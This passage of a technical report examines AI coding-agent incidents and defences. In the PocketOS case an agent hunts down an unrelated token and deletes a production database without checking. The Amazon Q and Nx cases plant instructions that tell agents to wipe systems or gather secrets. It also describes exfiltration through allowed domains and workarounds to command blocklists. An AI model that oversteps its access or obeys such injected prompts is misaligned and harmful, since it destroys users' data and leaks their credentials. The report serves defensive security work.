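No outsider redirected the session. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of disk storage. It needed a Railway token to do that, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services.

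The token also permitted every other operation in the account. The agent sent a single request to Railway's API, and Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, which PocketOS's customers were using. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. It also listed the safety rules it had broken. The model composed this answer, which Crane calls a confession, after the fact, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The rules were text in a prompt, and neither the harness nor Railway enforced them.

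Accounts of the incident differ on several points, but Crane's post and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page both date the deletion to 24 April. His post is dated 25 April and places it "yesterday afternoon".

Crane wrote that Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so PocketOS's backups disappeared with it. He restored a copy he still had from three months earlier, and his customers went back to work with large gaps in their records while he rebuilt bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. He had waited 30 hours for Railway to say whether it could recover the rest. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* instead reports that Railway wiped all of PocketOS's backups and that the outage lasted 30 hours.

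PocketOS got all its data back, according to Abdelwahab, Railway's head of solutions, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, whether or not customers set up their own. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* quotes Crane confirming the recovery on 27 April. The lasting damage therefore seems to have been small, though the rental firms spent a Saturday serving customers whose reservations they couldn't see.

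The offsite copy limited the loss, and a delay before deletion could have prevented most of the disruption. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but deletions requested through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane writes that every Railway token can do anything in the account. Abdelwahab writes that Railway offers tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment, and that PocketOS's token had the broadest scope available. He concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

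Narrower tokens existed, as Abdelwahab says, but they limit where a request can act more than what it can do. PocketOS presumably needed to manage the web addresses of its live service. Even the narrowest token for that would have given access to the production environment and, going by Abdelwahab's description, allowed the deletion of volumes there. A token that permitted only changes to web addresses would have stopped the agent. Storing the token where the session couldn't read it would also have stopped the agent, without hindering the staging job, which needed no access to production.

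### Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is the coding assistant of Amazon's cloud division, AWS. In July 2025 an attacker added an instruction to Q's extension for the code editor VS Code, and AWS released it to users. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, which first reported the attack, quotes the instruction as telling an agent to return the computer to a "near-factory state" and to delete files and cloud resources.

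Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* found that the altered extension was meant to start Q's command-line program itself, with every tool approved in advance and without asking the user anything. The attacker therefore didn't have to hide the prompt in a web page and wait for an agent to read it. The agent would have run as the developer, with access to the developer's files and any cloud login that Q could use.

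The attacker used a stolen AWS credential to get the instruction into the extension. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) says the extension's build system held an "inappropriately scoped" GitHub token. A second AWS notice (2025) explains that if CodeBuild, AWS's service for building and testing software, automatically built an outsider's pull request, code in the request could read such a token from the build machine's memory. The stolen token let the attacker write to the extension's repository, and the release process automatically included the attacker's change.

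Zenity Labs reconstructed the next steps from public GitHub records. On 13 July the attacker stored the instruction in one file and changed the packaging script to fetch it only for production builds, so ordinary tests would not have revealed it. AWS released the altered extension as version 1.84.0 on 17 July, removed the change the next day and published a clean version about 31 hours after the bad one.

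According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025), users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times. That figure is the total since launch, and the number of users who received version 1.84.0 is unknown.

A syntax error in the attacker's code prevented the deletions, and AWS says the code didn't change any customer's systems. According to the vulnerability record in Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), the code did run when a developer opened the editor, but the error stopped it from successfully calling the Q command-line tool.

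Corey Quinn, a commentator on AWS, disputes that the company could know this. In The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach*, he points out that the instruction told the agent to log its deletions in a file on the same computer, which AWS could not inspect. But AWS didn't need to inspect customers' computers if the error would stop the call on all of them. The conclusion depends on AWS's analysis of the code, and AWS didn't specify the error in its notice.

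How the attacker first got in is less certain. The attacker told 404 Media that AWS handed over administrator credentials after a pull request in late June. Zenity Labs found no public record of activity in June by the account that later planted the instruction. The pull request could have come from a different account, which would fit AWS's explanation, but nobody outside AWS seems to have found the request that extracted the token. Zenity's co-founder, Michael Bargury, asked whether the token covered one repository or all of AWS's projects on GitHub. AWS's notices name two repositories and don't list the token's permissions.

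With a read-only token, CodeBuild could still have fetched and tested an outsider's change, but the outsider could not have used the token to write to the repository. AWS now advises customers to remove write permission unless it is absolutely necessary. Some CodeBuild features, such as setting up the notifications that start automatic builds, need more than read access, so a team might need one credential for setup and another for running outsiders' code.

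A short-lived token might also have helped. If the attacker really obtained the token in late June, it still worked about two weeks later. If it had expired within an hour, the attacker would have had to use it within that hour or steal another.

The possible damage to developers who installed the extension depended on their credentials. If a developer's computer held only a login for a test account, Q could not have deleted any production servers. The files on the computer would still have been exposed without a sandbox.

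### The Nx packages

Nx, a tool for building JavaScript software, had 4.6 million downloads a week in August 2025 (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025, *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*). On 26 August an attacker used the maintainers' npm token to publish versions of Nx that stole credentials from anyone who installed them.

OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025) reproduces the maintainers' advisory, which traces the theft of that token through two automated workflows. The first checked pull request titles. A flaw let a specially written title run commands, and because the workflow used GitHub's more permissive trigger, those commands ran with a token that could write to the repository. The maintainers removed this workflow from the main branch the day after adding it, once someone had described the flaw publicly, but it remained on older branches,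 and the attacker sent a pull request to one of those.

The title check had no access to the npm token, so the maintainers at first thought the flaw could not expose any secrets. But the check's GitHub token could start the second workflow, which published Nx and did have the npm token. The attacker started an altered version of that workflow, which sent the npm token to an outside address. A review of the title check's secrets would not have shown that one token could be used to get the other.

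*S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's postmortem for the maintainers, adds that the repository still had an old GitHub default that gave workflow tokens write access. GitHub had switched the default to read-only in February 2023, but only for new repositories. The maintainers also required a second factor for logging in to npm, but the token could publish without one.

The attacker's packages ran a script during installation, with the permissions of whoever installed them. The script collected environment variables and tokens for GitHub and npm. It also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, started any it found with approval prompts turned off, and prompted them to list files that might contain secrets or cryptocurrency wallets. It then used the victim's GitHub login to create a public repository in their account and uploaded the results there.

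Some victims had never chosen to install Nx. According to the advisory, an Nx extension for VS Code downloaded the latest version of the package just to check its version number, so opening the editor was enough to run the script.

Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets published this way, including over 2,000 distinct ones that Wiz or others confirmed as genuine. In a second wave, someone used the stolen GitHub tokens to make public more than 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts. Wiz found thousands of working credentials in those repositories. In a third wave, someone used two compromised users' accounts to publish more than 500 repositories belonging to one organisation.

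npm removed the main malicious packages about four hours after the first ones appeared, which limited the number of new victims. It did nothing for people whose tokens the attacker already had. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked on the morning of 28 August, more than a day after GitHub had taken the uploaded data offline. Nearly 80% worked on the evening of the 29th. GitHub then revoked tokens in bulk, and by the next evening only about 5% worked. Most owners evidently hadn't acted by then, perhaps because they didn't know. Wiz alerted more than 50 badly affected organisations, and the vast majority told it that this was the first they had heard of the attack.

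The maintainers could have prevented the attacker from starting the publishing workflow by giving the title check a read-only token. Nx has also replaced its stored npm token with Trusted Publisher, a system in which npm accepts releases from an approved workflow without a long-lived secret that could be stolen. This change alone might not have stopped the attack, because the attacker ran an altered version of the publishing workflow. To address that weakness, the maintainers now also require a person to approve each release with a second factor.

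Wiz found that the malware sent data out only when it could create a repository, so a GitHub token without that permission would have blocked the upload. A token limited to the repository in use would have restricted the second wave to that repository. But the attacker could have chosen another way to send data out, and the npm tokens and environment variables would then still have leaked.

### What narrower grants would have prevented

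Amazon Q and Nx each have two rows below because each attack used one credential to compromise the software and other credentials on the computers that installed it.

| Case | Credential | What it permitted beyond the job | What limited the loss | Narrower grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Railway token for managing web addresses | Every operation in the account, including deleting volumes | Offsite backups | Changes to web addresses only, or no access from staging sessions |
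| Amazon Q, build system | GitHub token in CodeBuild | Writing to the repository while building outsiders' changes | AWS removed the code after about a day | Read access only |
| Amazon Q, users | The developer's account and any cloud login | Deleting files and cloud resources | The attacker's syntax error | A sandbox, and a cloud login for test resources only |
| Nx, maintainers | Workflow token, then the npm token | Starting the publishing workflow from a title check | npm removed the packages after about four hours | Read access only for the title check |
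| Nx, users | GitHub login and other stored tokens | Creating repositories and publishing private ones | GitHub's bulk revocation | A short-lived token for one repository |

These conclusions are inferences, since nobody has rerun the incidents with different permissions. They are strongest where the service would have refused the harmful request. For example, GitHub would have rejected the attacker's change to Amazon Q if the token had been read-only. It is harder to predict what an attacker or agent would have done after a refusal. The PocketOS agent had already searched for a credential when it met an obstacle, so it might have kept looking if the token it found had been narrower.

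Restricting some of these grants would also inconvenience developers more than restricting others. Checking a title doesn't require write access to a repository, so a read-only token would not have hindered Nx's maintainers. But a token that covered only one repository would hinder a developer who works on twenty a day.

### Harm that needed an agent

The PocketOS incident is the clearest case of harm that depended on an agent. When its own credential failed, the agent searched for another, found a token in a file unrelated to its work, and used it to delete a volume. Some models did much the same with a colleague's credential in Lim and Neo's continuation audits. A thief could have done the same damage with the token, but no thief had it. A conventional deployment script would have stopped with an error when its credential failed, though an engineer could have made the same mistake as the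 agent.

In the Amazon Q case, the attacker stole the token and altered the extension without using an agent. The attacker planned to have an agent do the deleting but didn't need one, because the extension could already run code on the developer's computer, and ordinary code can delete files and call cloud services. Using an agent saved the attacker from writing separate instructions for each kind of computer and cloud account. It also added a step that could fail, and the syntax error was in the call to the agent.

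Based on Wiz's figures, the AI agents accounted for a rough estimate of less than 5% of the confirmed secrets leaked in the Nx incident. About half of the victims had at least one of the three AI tools installed, but the tools sent out data in under a quarter of cases. The roughly 20,000 files leaked this way contained fewer than 100 different working secrets, compared with more than 2,000 confirmed secrets in the whole leak. The percentage is approximate because the two counts may not cover exactly the same victims. The GitHub tokens that caused the second wave came from the conventional part of the script.

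The agents failed for several reasons. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* found that only 95 of 366 targeted systems produced the requested list of files, and suggests that many models refused. Wiz found that Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests, and did so more often when the attacker described the job as a penetration test. Other attempts failed because the user had run out of credit or had never logged in, or because the tool searched only Nx's own folder. Almost a quarter of the attempts with Gemini failed because, by default, it could not read outside the current project, however the attacker worded the request.

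The results date from August 2025 and came from three hastily written prompts. A more careful attacker might get more from newer agents, which search better but also recognise more attacks. The request for wallet files consisted largely of file names and folders that a short script could have checked, so the attacker had little need for an agent.

Attackers had already used stolen developer credentials without any AI tools. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* lists an attack on Kong's Ingress Controller, networking software, in which the attacker used a stolen personal GitHub token. In an attack on Rspack, another JavaScript build tool, the attacker obtained a maintainer's token with permissions for the whole organisation. Both attacks, like the one on Nx, began with automated workflows that gave outsiders too much access. Matt Moore of the security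 company Chainguard says of Amazon Q that AI "wasn't the problem. It was the bait." That description is fair for Amazon Q and mostly fair for Nx, but it doesn't fit PocketOS.

### Incidents that nobody reports

None of these reports gives the number of sessions in which an agent could have done similar damage but didn't, so they can't show how often such incidents happen. The PocketOS deletion could have been the only one in a hundred million comparable sessions or one of many that week.

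The three incidents also became public for unusual reasons. While his customers were in trouble, Crane wrote a long post naming both companies he blamed. The person who altered Amazon Q wanted publicity and spoke to a reporter. The Nx malware published what it stole. If it had copied the tokens to a private server instead, Wiz and GitGuardian would have had much less to count.

The Amazon Q incident was a near miss, and the public might not have learned of it from AWS alone. AWS released the clean version on 19 July (UTC) but published its first notice almost five days later, about eleven hours after 404 Media's story. McLaughlin, a reporter at The Information, notes that the attacker reportedly wanted to see whether Amazon would admit what had happened, and concludes that Amazon failed that test. AWS may have been waiting to finish its investigation, but companies generally have little reason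 to announce a failed attack.

Accidents inside a company are even easier to miss. Abdelwahab says Railway handled the agent's request the same way it would have handled one from a command-line tool or a CI pipeline. If PocketOS had lost an unimportant test volume, someone might have restored it and blamed a colleague, since nothing in the log would have shown that an agent was responsible. A session in which an agent finds a spare token and doesn't use it would probably not appear in any incident database.

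## Limiting a session with isolation, narrow tokens and credential brokers

The safety rules in the PocketOS agent's prompt didn't protect the database, because nothing outside the model enforced them. Muruaga (2026) likewise argues in *Bounded Agents* that an instruction to "always ask before deleting" is weaker than a gate outside the model that blocks deletions until a person approves them.

Rules files such as `AGENTS.md` have the same weakness, and an attacker with write access can also change the rules. OWASP recommends reviewing changes to these files as carefully as changes to the CI pipeline. Instructions are still worth writing, since an explicit rule stopped two of the three models in Lim and Neo's audits from unlocking read-only files.

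Even a rule that the harness enforces can be easy to get around if it only matches the text of commands. Software Mansion's *Security*, a chapter of a guide to working with coding agents, gives the example of an agent that is forbidden to run the download tool `curl` and writes a Python script to do the same job. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands collected from GitHub. A language model proposed ways around the lists, and the researchers tested them in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed, depending on the kind of workaround.

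Stronger limits take effect when a command tries to open a file, contact a server or use a credential. They apply regardless of the command's name or who suggested it.

### Sandboxes

Anthropic's Claude Code includes a sandbox for the shell commands it runs, but the sandbox is off by default. Once a developer turns it on, the operating system restricts each command and every process that the command starts. If a test runner launches a malicious script, the same restrictions apply to the script.

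By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer has added. Even in the project folder, it can't edit a few files, including Claude Code's settings and Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. Programs outside the sandbox load these files, so a command that could edit them could make its own code run later with the developer's full access.

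A sandboxed command can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards its requests. The proxy checks each server's name against a list of allowed domains, which starts empty.

Reading is much less restricted. Sandboxed commands can read almost any file on the computer, including credential files, unless the developer blocks access. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to block, so the developer has to name the files and environment variables or turn on a setting that makes the home folder unreadable. OpenAI's Codex has a similar option to make chosen files unreadable while commands keep write access to the project.

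Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt asked Claude to read the employee's Amazon credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the employee had entered the prompt, a classifier looking for departures from the user's request had nothing unusual to detect. Making the credentials unreadable or blocking the outside address would have stopped the theft.

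The sandbox also has gaps. It covers only shell commands, so Claude's file tools and any MCP servers run outside it. Blocking a file for sandboxed commands doesn't stop Claude's file-reading tool from opening it, because that tool follows separate permission rules. When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may try to run it again outside, and an allow rule that matches the command approves the retry without a prompt. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it. The retries and this fallback are on by default, but developers can switch off both.

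Running the whole harness inside a container or virtual machine puts the file tools and local MCP servers under the same limits. A container shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the computer it runs on, so a kernel flaw could let code escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, but neither option is completely secure, and the harness can have flaws too. Rashidi reports that contestants at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking competition, demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded attacks that worked only when an agent's permission checks were turned off.

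An attacker can also send data out through an address on the allowed list. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine that must be able to contact Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic, an outsider reported that a file containing hidden instructions and the attacker's own API key could make Claude upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic's fix rejects requests to its servers that lack the virtual machine's own session token.

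Most coding sessions need GitHub, which presents the same problem. If the proxy checks only the address, an attacker could plant an instruction that contains their own GitHub token and tells the agent to push private code to their repository.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which announced the sandbox, claimed that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated". The company now describes the sandbox, more accurately, as "not a complete isolation boundary". One reason is that the agent's changes remain after the session ends. Anthropic warns that an agent with write access to a project can still modify its code, and if a developer later runs that code in an ordinary terminal, it runs with the developer's full authority.

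### Tokens limited by repository, operation and lifetime

A sandbox can block GitHub altogether, but if it allows GitHub, it usually can't restrict the session to one repository because the requests are encrypted. The token has to set that limit. The developer, or software acting for them, asks GitHub for a token that covers one repository, certain operations and a fixed period. The session sends the token with each request, and GitHub rejects any request outside the token's scope. Text in the prompt can't widen the scope because GitHub enforces it on its own servers.

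GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's machines and delivers its results as a pull request, has such limits built in. According to Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com*, it can access only the repository where it is creating the pull request and can push only to branches whose names begin with `copilot/`. It does not receive the secrets stored for the repository's automated workflows, except those the team adds to a separate environment for the agent. A firewall also restricts which hosts the agent can reach. It always allows those Copilot needs to work with GitHub and, by default, a recommended list of others.

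Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* explains that automated workflows don't run on the agent's changes until someone with write access approves them. Without that approval step, a CI runner could execute the agent's code with access to deployment secrets. The protection depends on how carefully the approver checks the change, including any scripts the tests will run.

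Teams that use other agents have to set up these limits themselves, and GitHub's permissions are fairly coarse. Permission to write to a repository's contents covers every branch and also allows merging pull requests and creating releases, so an agent that has it could merge its own work if no rule requires a review. To restrict the agent to one branch, the team needs branch rules on GitHub or a broker that checks each push.

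A thief who copies a one-hour token ten minutes after GitHub issued it has 50 minutes to use it. But a hijacked session can do its damage while the token is valid, so a one-hour token for a whole cloud account is still very dangerous.

### Credential brokers

A command that receives a token can print it or send it elsewhere. A credential broker prevents this by keeping the token outside the session. In the arrangement Anthropic recommends, the agent sends a request without the credential, and a proxy outside the sandbox adds it and forwards the request. The proxy can also block requests to particular destinations and log what passes through.

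Git and package managers normally encrypt their requests all the way to the service, so an ordinary proxy can see the destination but can't insert a token. A credential broker can decrypt each request, add the token and encrypt the request again, provided that programs in the session trust the broker's certificate. Alternatively, the agent can call a tool, such as an MCP server, that makes the authenticated request from outside the session.

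Claude Code can use the decrypting method on a developer's own computer. When the developer masks a credential, sandboxed commands see only a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real value in requests to servers the developer has approved. A command that prints its environment variables therefore reveals only the placeholder. With Amazon's keys, the command uses the key to sign each request, so the proxy has to sign the request again with the real key.

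Developers should test a mask before relying on it. Masking depends on an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic. On macOS, Claude Code blocks a masked file completely, so tools that log in with that file stop working. If the developer's pattern for finding the secret in a file matches nothing, Claude Code by default leaves the real file readable.

Masking prevents a command from copying the credential but doesn't limit what the command can do with it at an approved server. If the token permits deleting repositories, a command that holds only the placeholder can still delete one. If the token permits creating credentials, the command could request one, and the service's reply would contain the new secret in plain text.

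A broker that inspects each operation can remove more authority. Claude Code on the web, which runs sessions on Anthropic's servers, uses one for Git. The session has a limited credential for the broker and no GitHub token. The broker checks that credential and the contents of each request, such as whether a push goes to the configured branch, before it attaches the real token. It would have refused the push to the build-settings repository in the earlier example, even if the real token covered that repository. But it would accept a backdoor pushed to the configured branch, because the session is allowed to push there.

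### A separate identity for the agent

A company can create a separate account or app for the agent on each service and issue session tokens in the agent's name, instead of letting it use the developer's account. The agent's actions are then logged under its own name, and an administrator can revoke its access while the developer keeps working.

Claude Cowork gives each session its own token. According to Anthropic, the user's credentials stay in the computer's keychain, while the virtual machine receives a token with reduced scope that an administrator can revoke without affecting the user's login. Separate session tokens also make changes easier to trace than a shared agent account does. If 200 developers share an account, the log records that an agent pushed a change, but not which session pushed it or who started that session.

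Giving an agent a separate identity limits what it can reach only if that identity has fewer permissions than the developer has. A separate identity can even extend the agent's reach, because a shared agent account tends to collect the permissions that every team needs. A developer's session could then reach repositories that the developer can't, which would make the agent a confused deputy in the original sense, as Tymshare's compiler was.

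Separate identities also affect code review. Many teams require someone other than the author to approve a change. If the agent counts as the author, the developer who requested the work could approve it without a second person looking at it. GitHub prevents this for Copilot by not counting the requester's approval of the agent's pull request.

Better logs still don't show why an agent acted. Anthropic notes that when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to leak data, the log shows a successful, authorised call. Anthropic hasn't settled whether agents should have their own identities or inherit the user's permissions, and expects the answer to be a blend.

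### Fixing a failing test and opening a pull request

Suppose a test fails in a company's private JavaScript repository, and a developer wants an agent to fix it and open a pull request. A setup step installs the project's dependencies before the agent starts, as in OpenAI's Codex cloud. The agent then works in a container with these limits:

| | What the task needs | What enforces the limit | What stays out of reach |
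|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Reading and writing the project and a temporary folder; reading the installed tools | A container that holds only these files | SSH keys, cloud credentials and other projects |
| Network | The model provider's server and a GitHub broker | A proxy outside the container | Production servers, the cloud provider, npm and all other addresses |
| Reading from GitHub | One repository and the issue about the failure | GitHub, through the token's scope | Other repositories |
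| Writing to GitHub | Pushing one new branch and opening a pull request | GitHub limits the repository; the broker limits the branch and operation | Other branches, merges and releases |
| Other credentials | None | The developer puts none in the container | Production keys, publishing tokens and MCP logins |

The broker's GitHub token needs write access to "contents" and "pull requests", and read access to "issues" and "metadata". It doesn't need the "workflows" permission, and without it GitHub would refuse a push that changed the project's automated workflows. If the fix needs another public package, the developer can add npm's address to the allowed list without supplying an npm token, because downloading public packages doesn't require one.

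The pull request may start a CI runner outside these limits, so the team should test the branch on a runner without deployment secrets or, as GitHub does for Copilot, hold the tests until someone has read the change.

A developer without a container or broker can partly limit a session with Claude Code's sandbox, a home folder the agent can't read and a token for one repository. But on a Mac, GitHub's command-line tool may fail inside the sandbox because it can't verify encrypted connections. Anthropic suggests running the tool outside the sandbox, where it has the developer's full access and stored login. That would restore much of the authority the developer removed, so it may be better for the agent to push the branch and the developer to open the pull request by hand.

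### A temporary grant for staging

Suppose the test fails only with data from the company's staging server, which the container can't reach. The agent asks the developer for permission to read order records from staging. If the developer agrees, the staging system issues the broker a token that only allows reading orders and expires after 15 minutes. The proxy opens the staging address for one command, and the broker attaches the token to that command's request. When the command ends, the broker revokes the token and the proxy closes the address.

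Claude Code's auto mode already limits extra network access to the command that needs it. The model lists the addresses, and the classifier reviews them together with the command before granting access. For credentials, Rashidi describes a research system called PORTICO, which issues temporary permissions for a subtask and withdraws them as soon as the subtask ends.

The token should come from an account that has no access to production, unlike the token the PocketOS agent found. Most database drivers can't connect from inside Claude Code's sandbox, even to an allowed address, because they don't use the proxy. Anthropic's workaround is to run the script outside the sandbox with full access. Offering the staging data through a web API or a tool that the broker controls is safer.

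Even after the token is revoked, the order records the agent has already read remain in the prompt for the rest of the session, and the agent could copy them into the pull request. If the company copies real customer data into its staging database, this is also a privacy problem.

### Private data, untrusted content and outward communication

One rule that addresses this kind of leak is never to give a single session all three ingredients that Willison identified in the GitHub MCP attack: private data, untrusted content and outward communication. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An attacker needs all three to steal data by prompt injection, because the instruction has to get in, there has to be private data to steal, and that data has to get out. If a session lacks any one of them, the theft fails even when the model obeys the instruction.

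Applied to the failing test, the rule gives different answers for different versions of the task:

| Session | Private data | Untrusted content | Outward communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private repository, with the limits above | Yes, the source code | Some, for instance in dependencies | No, because only staff can read the pull request |
| Public repository, with the same limits | No, because the code is already public | Yes, because anyone can write in the issue | Yes, because anyone can read the pull request |
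| Public repository, after the staging grant | Yes, the order records | Yes | Yes |

The staging grant makes the third session unsafe, even though the token is short-lived and read-only. The developer could avoid this by using a separate session that can read staging but never reads the issue and can't write to GitHub. If that session finds that some orders have no delivery date, the developer can pass this one fact to the agent that opens the pull request, without giving it the records.

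Software Mansion doubts that coding agents can usually follow the rule. It argues that the agents nearly always work with private code or on a private machine, and that blocking outward communication is "surprisingly impractical" because links, replies and tool calls can all carry data. The argument is convincing for an agent on a laptop with ordinary web access. The container above avoids most of these channels, but an agent inside it can't look up documentation online.

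The rule covers only theft. A stranger's comment can lead an agent to insert a backdoor even when no private data is involved, and the PocketOS agent destroyed data without reading any hostile text. Software Mansion widens the third element to include "meaningful side effects", which covers both kinds of damage. But changing code is a meaningful side effect, so almost every useful coding session has the third element under that version.

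Muruaga built a system that enforces a related rule automatically. It records a session's actions and blocks prohibited combinations, such as reading a confidential document and then sending an external message. To test the system without relying on the model to resist the attack, Muruaga inserted the attacker's action directly after the agent's first legitimate tool call. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, between 75% and 100% of attempted data thefts succeeded without the system, depending on the type of task, and none succeeded with it.

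Attacks that destroy or alter data were harder to stop. When Muruaga's system also compared actions with a description of the task, the success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destruction attacks and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation attacks. The system can block only the combinations that somebody has listed, and AgentDojo contains no programming tasks.

### Official guidance

OWASP recommends running coding agents in containers, virtual machines or temporary cloud workspaces, and blocking outbound connections when the task doesn't need them. It advises giving agents temporary credentials for the current task and keeping production credentials, deployment keys and organisation-wide secrets out of their reach. Bots that review pull requests should have no deployment keys, and a person should approve any commit or workflow change before a CI agent makes it.

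Storing secrets in environment variables doesn't hide them from a coding agent if the commands it runs inherit the developer's environment, as they usually do. OWASP nonetheless suggests environment variables, along with a vault service or an encrypted store, as a way to keep secrets out of the project folder. A vault or store keeps a secret from the agent only if the session can't open it.

Anthropic refers readers to guidance on adopting agentic AI from six government agencies, led by Australia's cyber security centre and including its US and UK counterparts. It also mentions a project on agent identity and authorisation at NIST, the US standards institute.

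### What the limits cost

Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, because commands inside the sandbox could run without approval. Fewer prompts could help developers notice a dangerous command, since the testers in Anthropic's study rejected fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated.

Anthropic repeated the 84% figure in 2026, but neither article gives the number of developers or sessions, or explains the method of comparison. When Anthropic made the comparison, Claude Code asked before running most commands. Auto mode now removes many of those prompts by itself, so a developer who turns on the sandbox today would probably see a smaller change. The figure also measures interruptions, not how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

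Some programs don't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Docker is incompatible with it, and on a Mac, Git can't connect over SSH. In many such cases, Anthropic suggests letting the program run outside the sandbox, which gives it the developer's full access again. A team that makes several of these exceptions may have much less protection than one would expect from its settings.

Muruaga's system made 99% of its decisions in at most 0.24 milliseconds each on an otherwise idle machine. But it also stopped agents from finishing some legitimate work, lowering task success by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 points in the other. Virtual machines can be quick too. Anthropic says that Firecracker, a lightweight type, can start in under 125 milliseconds.

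Maintaining the isolation can be harder. Claude Cowork originally ran the whole agent in its virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the product was unusable. The isolation also kept out the monitoring software that companies use to detect attacks on staff computers. Anthropic now lets administrators export event logs, but these don't replace live monitoring. Anthropic also moved the agent's main loop and local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some servers had to work with other programs on the computer. The code that Claude runs is still isolated, but the local servers now have the same access as any other program the user installs.

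## Deriving permissions from the task and testing the result

In the failing-test example, someone worked out in advance which repository, branch and servers the agent would need. A developer who starts twenty sessions a day is unlikely to do that for each one. Researchers have therefore built systems that derive a session's permissions from the developer's request.

### Why the request doesn't settle the permissions

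Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, contrast agents with Android apps. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and a reviewer can compare the list with the code. An agent has no fixed code to compare with such a list, because the model works out the steps as it goes.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. The agent needs write access to one comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, which needs only read access. The system could clear the agent's context and derive new permissions, but the agent would lose everything it had learned. If the system keeps the context, it has to derive the new permissions while possibly hostile text from the issue page is still in the prompt.

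Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) describe the same problem with GitHub's MCP server in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*. An older personal token with the usual repository scope gives an agent about 40 tools that work across all of the user's repositories, including 16 that can make changes. Summarising the open issues of one repository takes two read-only tools. A token limited to those two would be safe for that task, but the agent could not use it for the next one, fixing a failing build.

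Sometimes there is no single smallest set of permissions. Suppose an agent can diagnose a failed build by either reading the CI logs or rerunning the build against a test database. Each method needs a permission that the other doesn't, so neither set contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) raises this issue about MiniScope, a system that picks the permissions for a proposed plan. MiniScope accounts for broad permissions including narrower ones and uses a cost model to choose among the remaining options, but its developers don't discuss whether the best choice is unique. In the build example, whoever set the costs would in effect have chosen between the logs and the database.

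A common objection is that ambiguous language can't yield precise permissions. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) replies that escrow and smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement automatically) already authorise one particular task instead of a general class of operations. But a smart contract is written in code and an escrow agreement normally spells out its conditions, while a request like "Fix the login bug" doesn't name any files.

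### Tools, calls, arguments and sub-agents

The simplest way to limit an agent is to leave a tool out of the list the harness offers the model. Iyer and Babu (2026) point out in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* that an agent summarising an email doesn't need tools for sending, forwarding or deleting one. This works less well for coding agents because they do so much through a single tool, the shell. Removing the shell would stop the agent from running the tests.

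A system can also check each call as the agent makes it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of popular agent frameworks, which let developers choose an agent's tools but by default don't check whether a particular call is authorised.

Such checks are more useful if they cover the arguments, for instance by allowing `git push` only to one branch. In tests, researchers compared Progent, a system described below, with a defence that selected tools for each task but ignored their arguments. That defence stopped fewer attacks and prevented more legitimate work, because it had to either remove a tool completely or allow every use of it.

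Finally, an agent that delegates part of its work can give the sub-agent fewer permissions than it has itself.

### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the policy, a list of rules naming the permitted tools and arguments. Progent checks every tool call before it reaches the tool and blocks any call that matches no rule.

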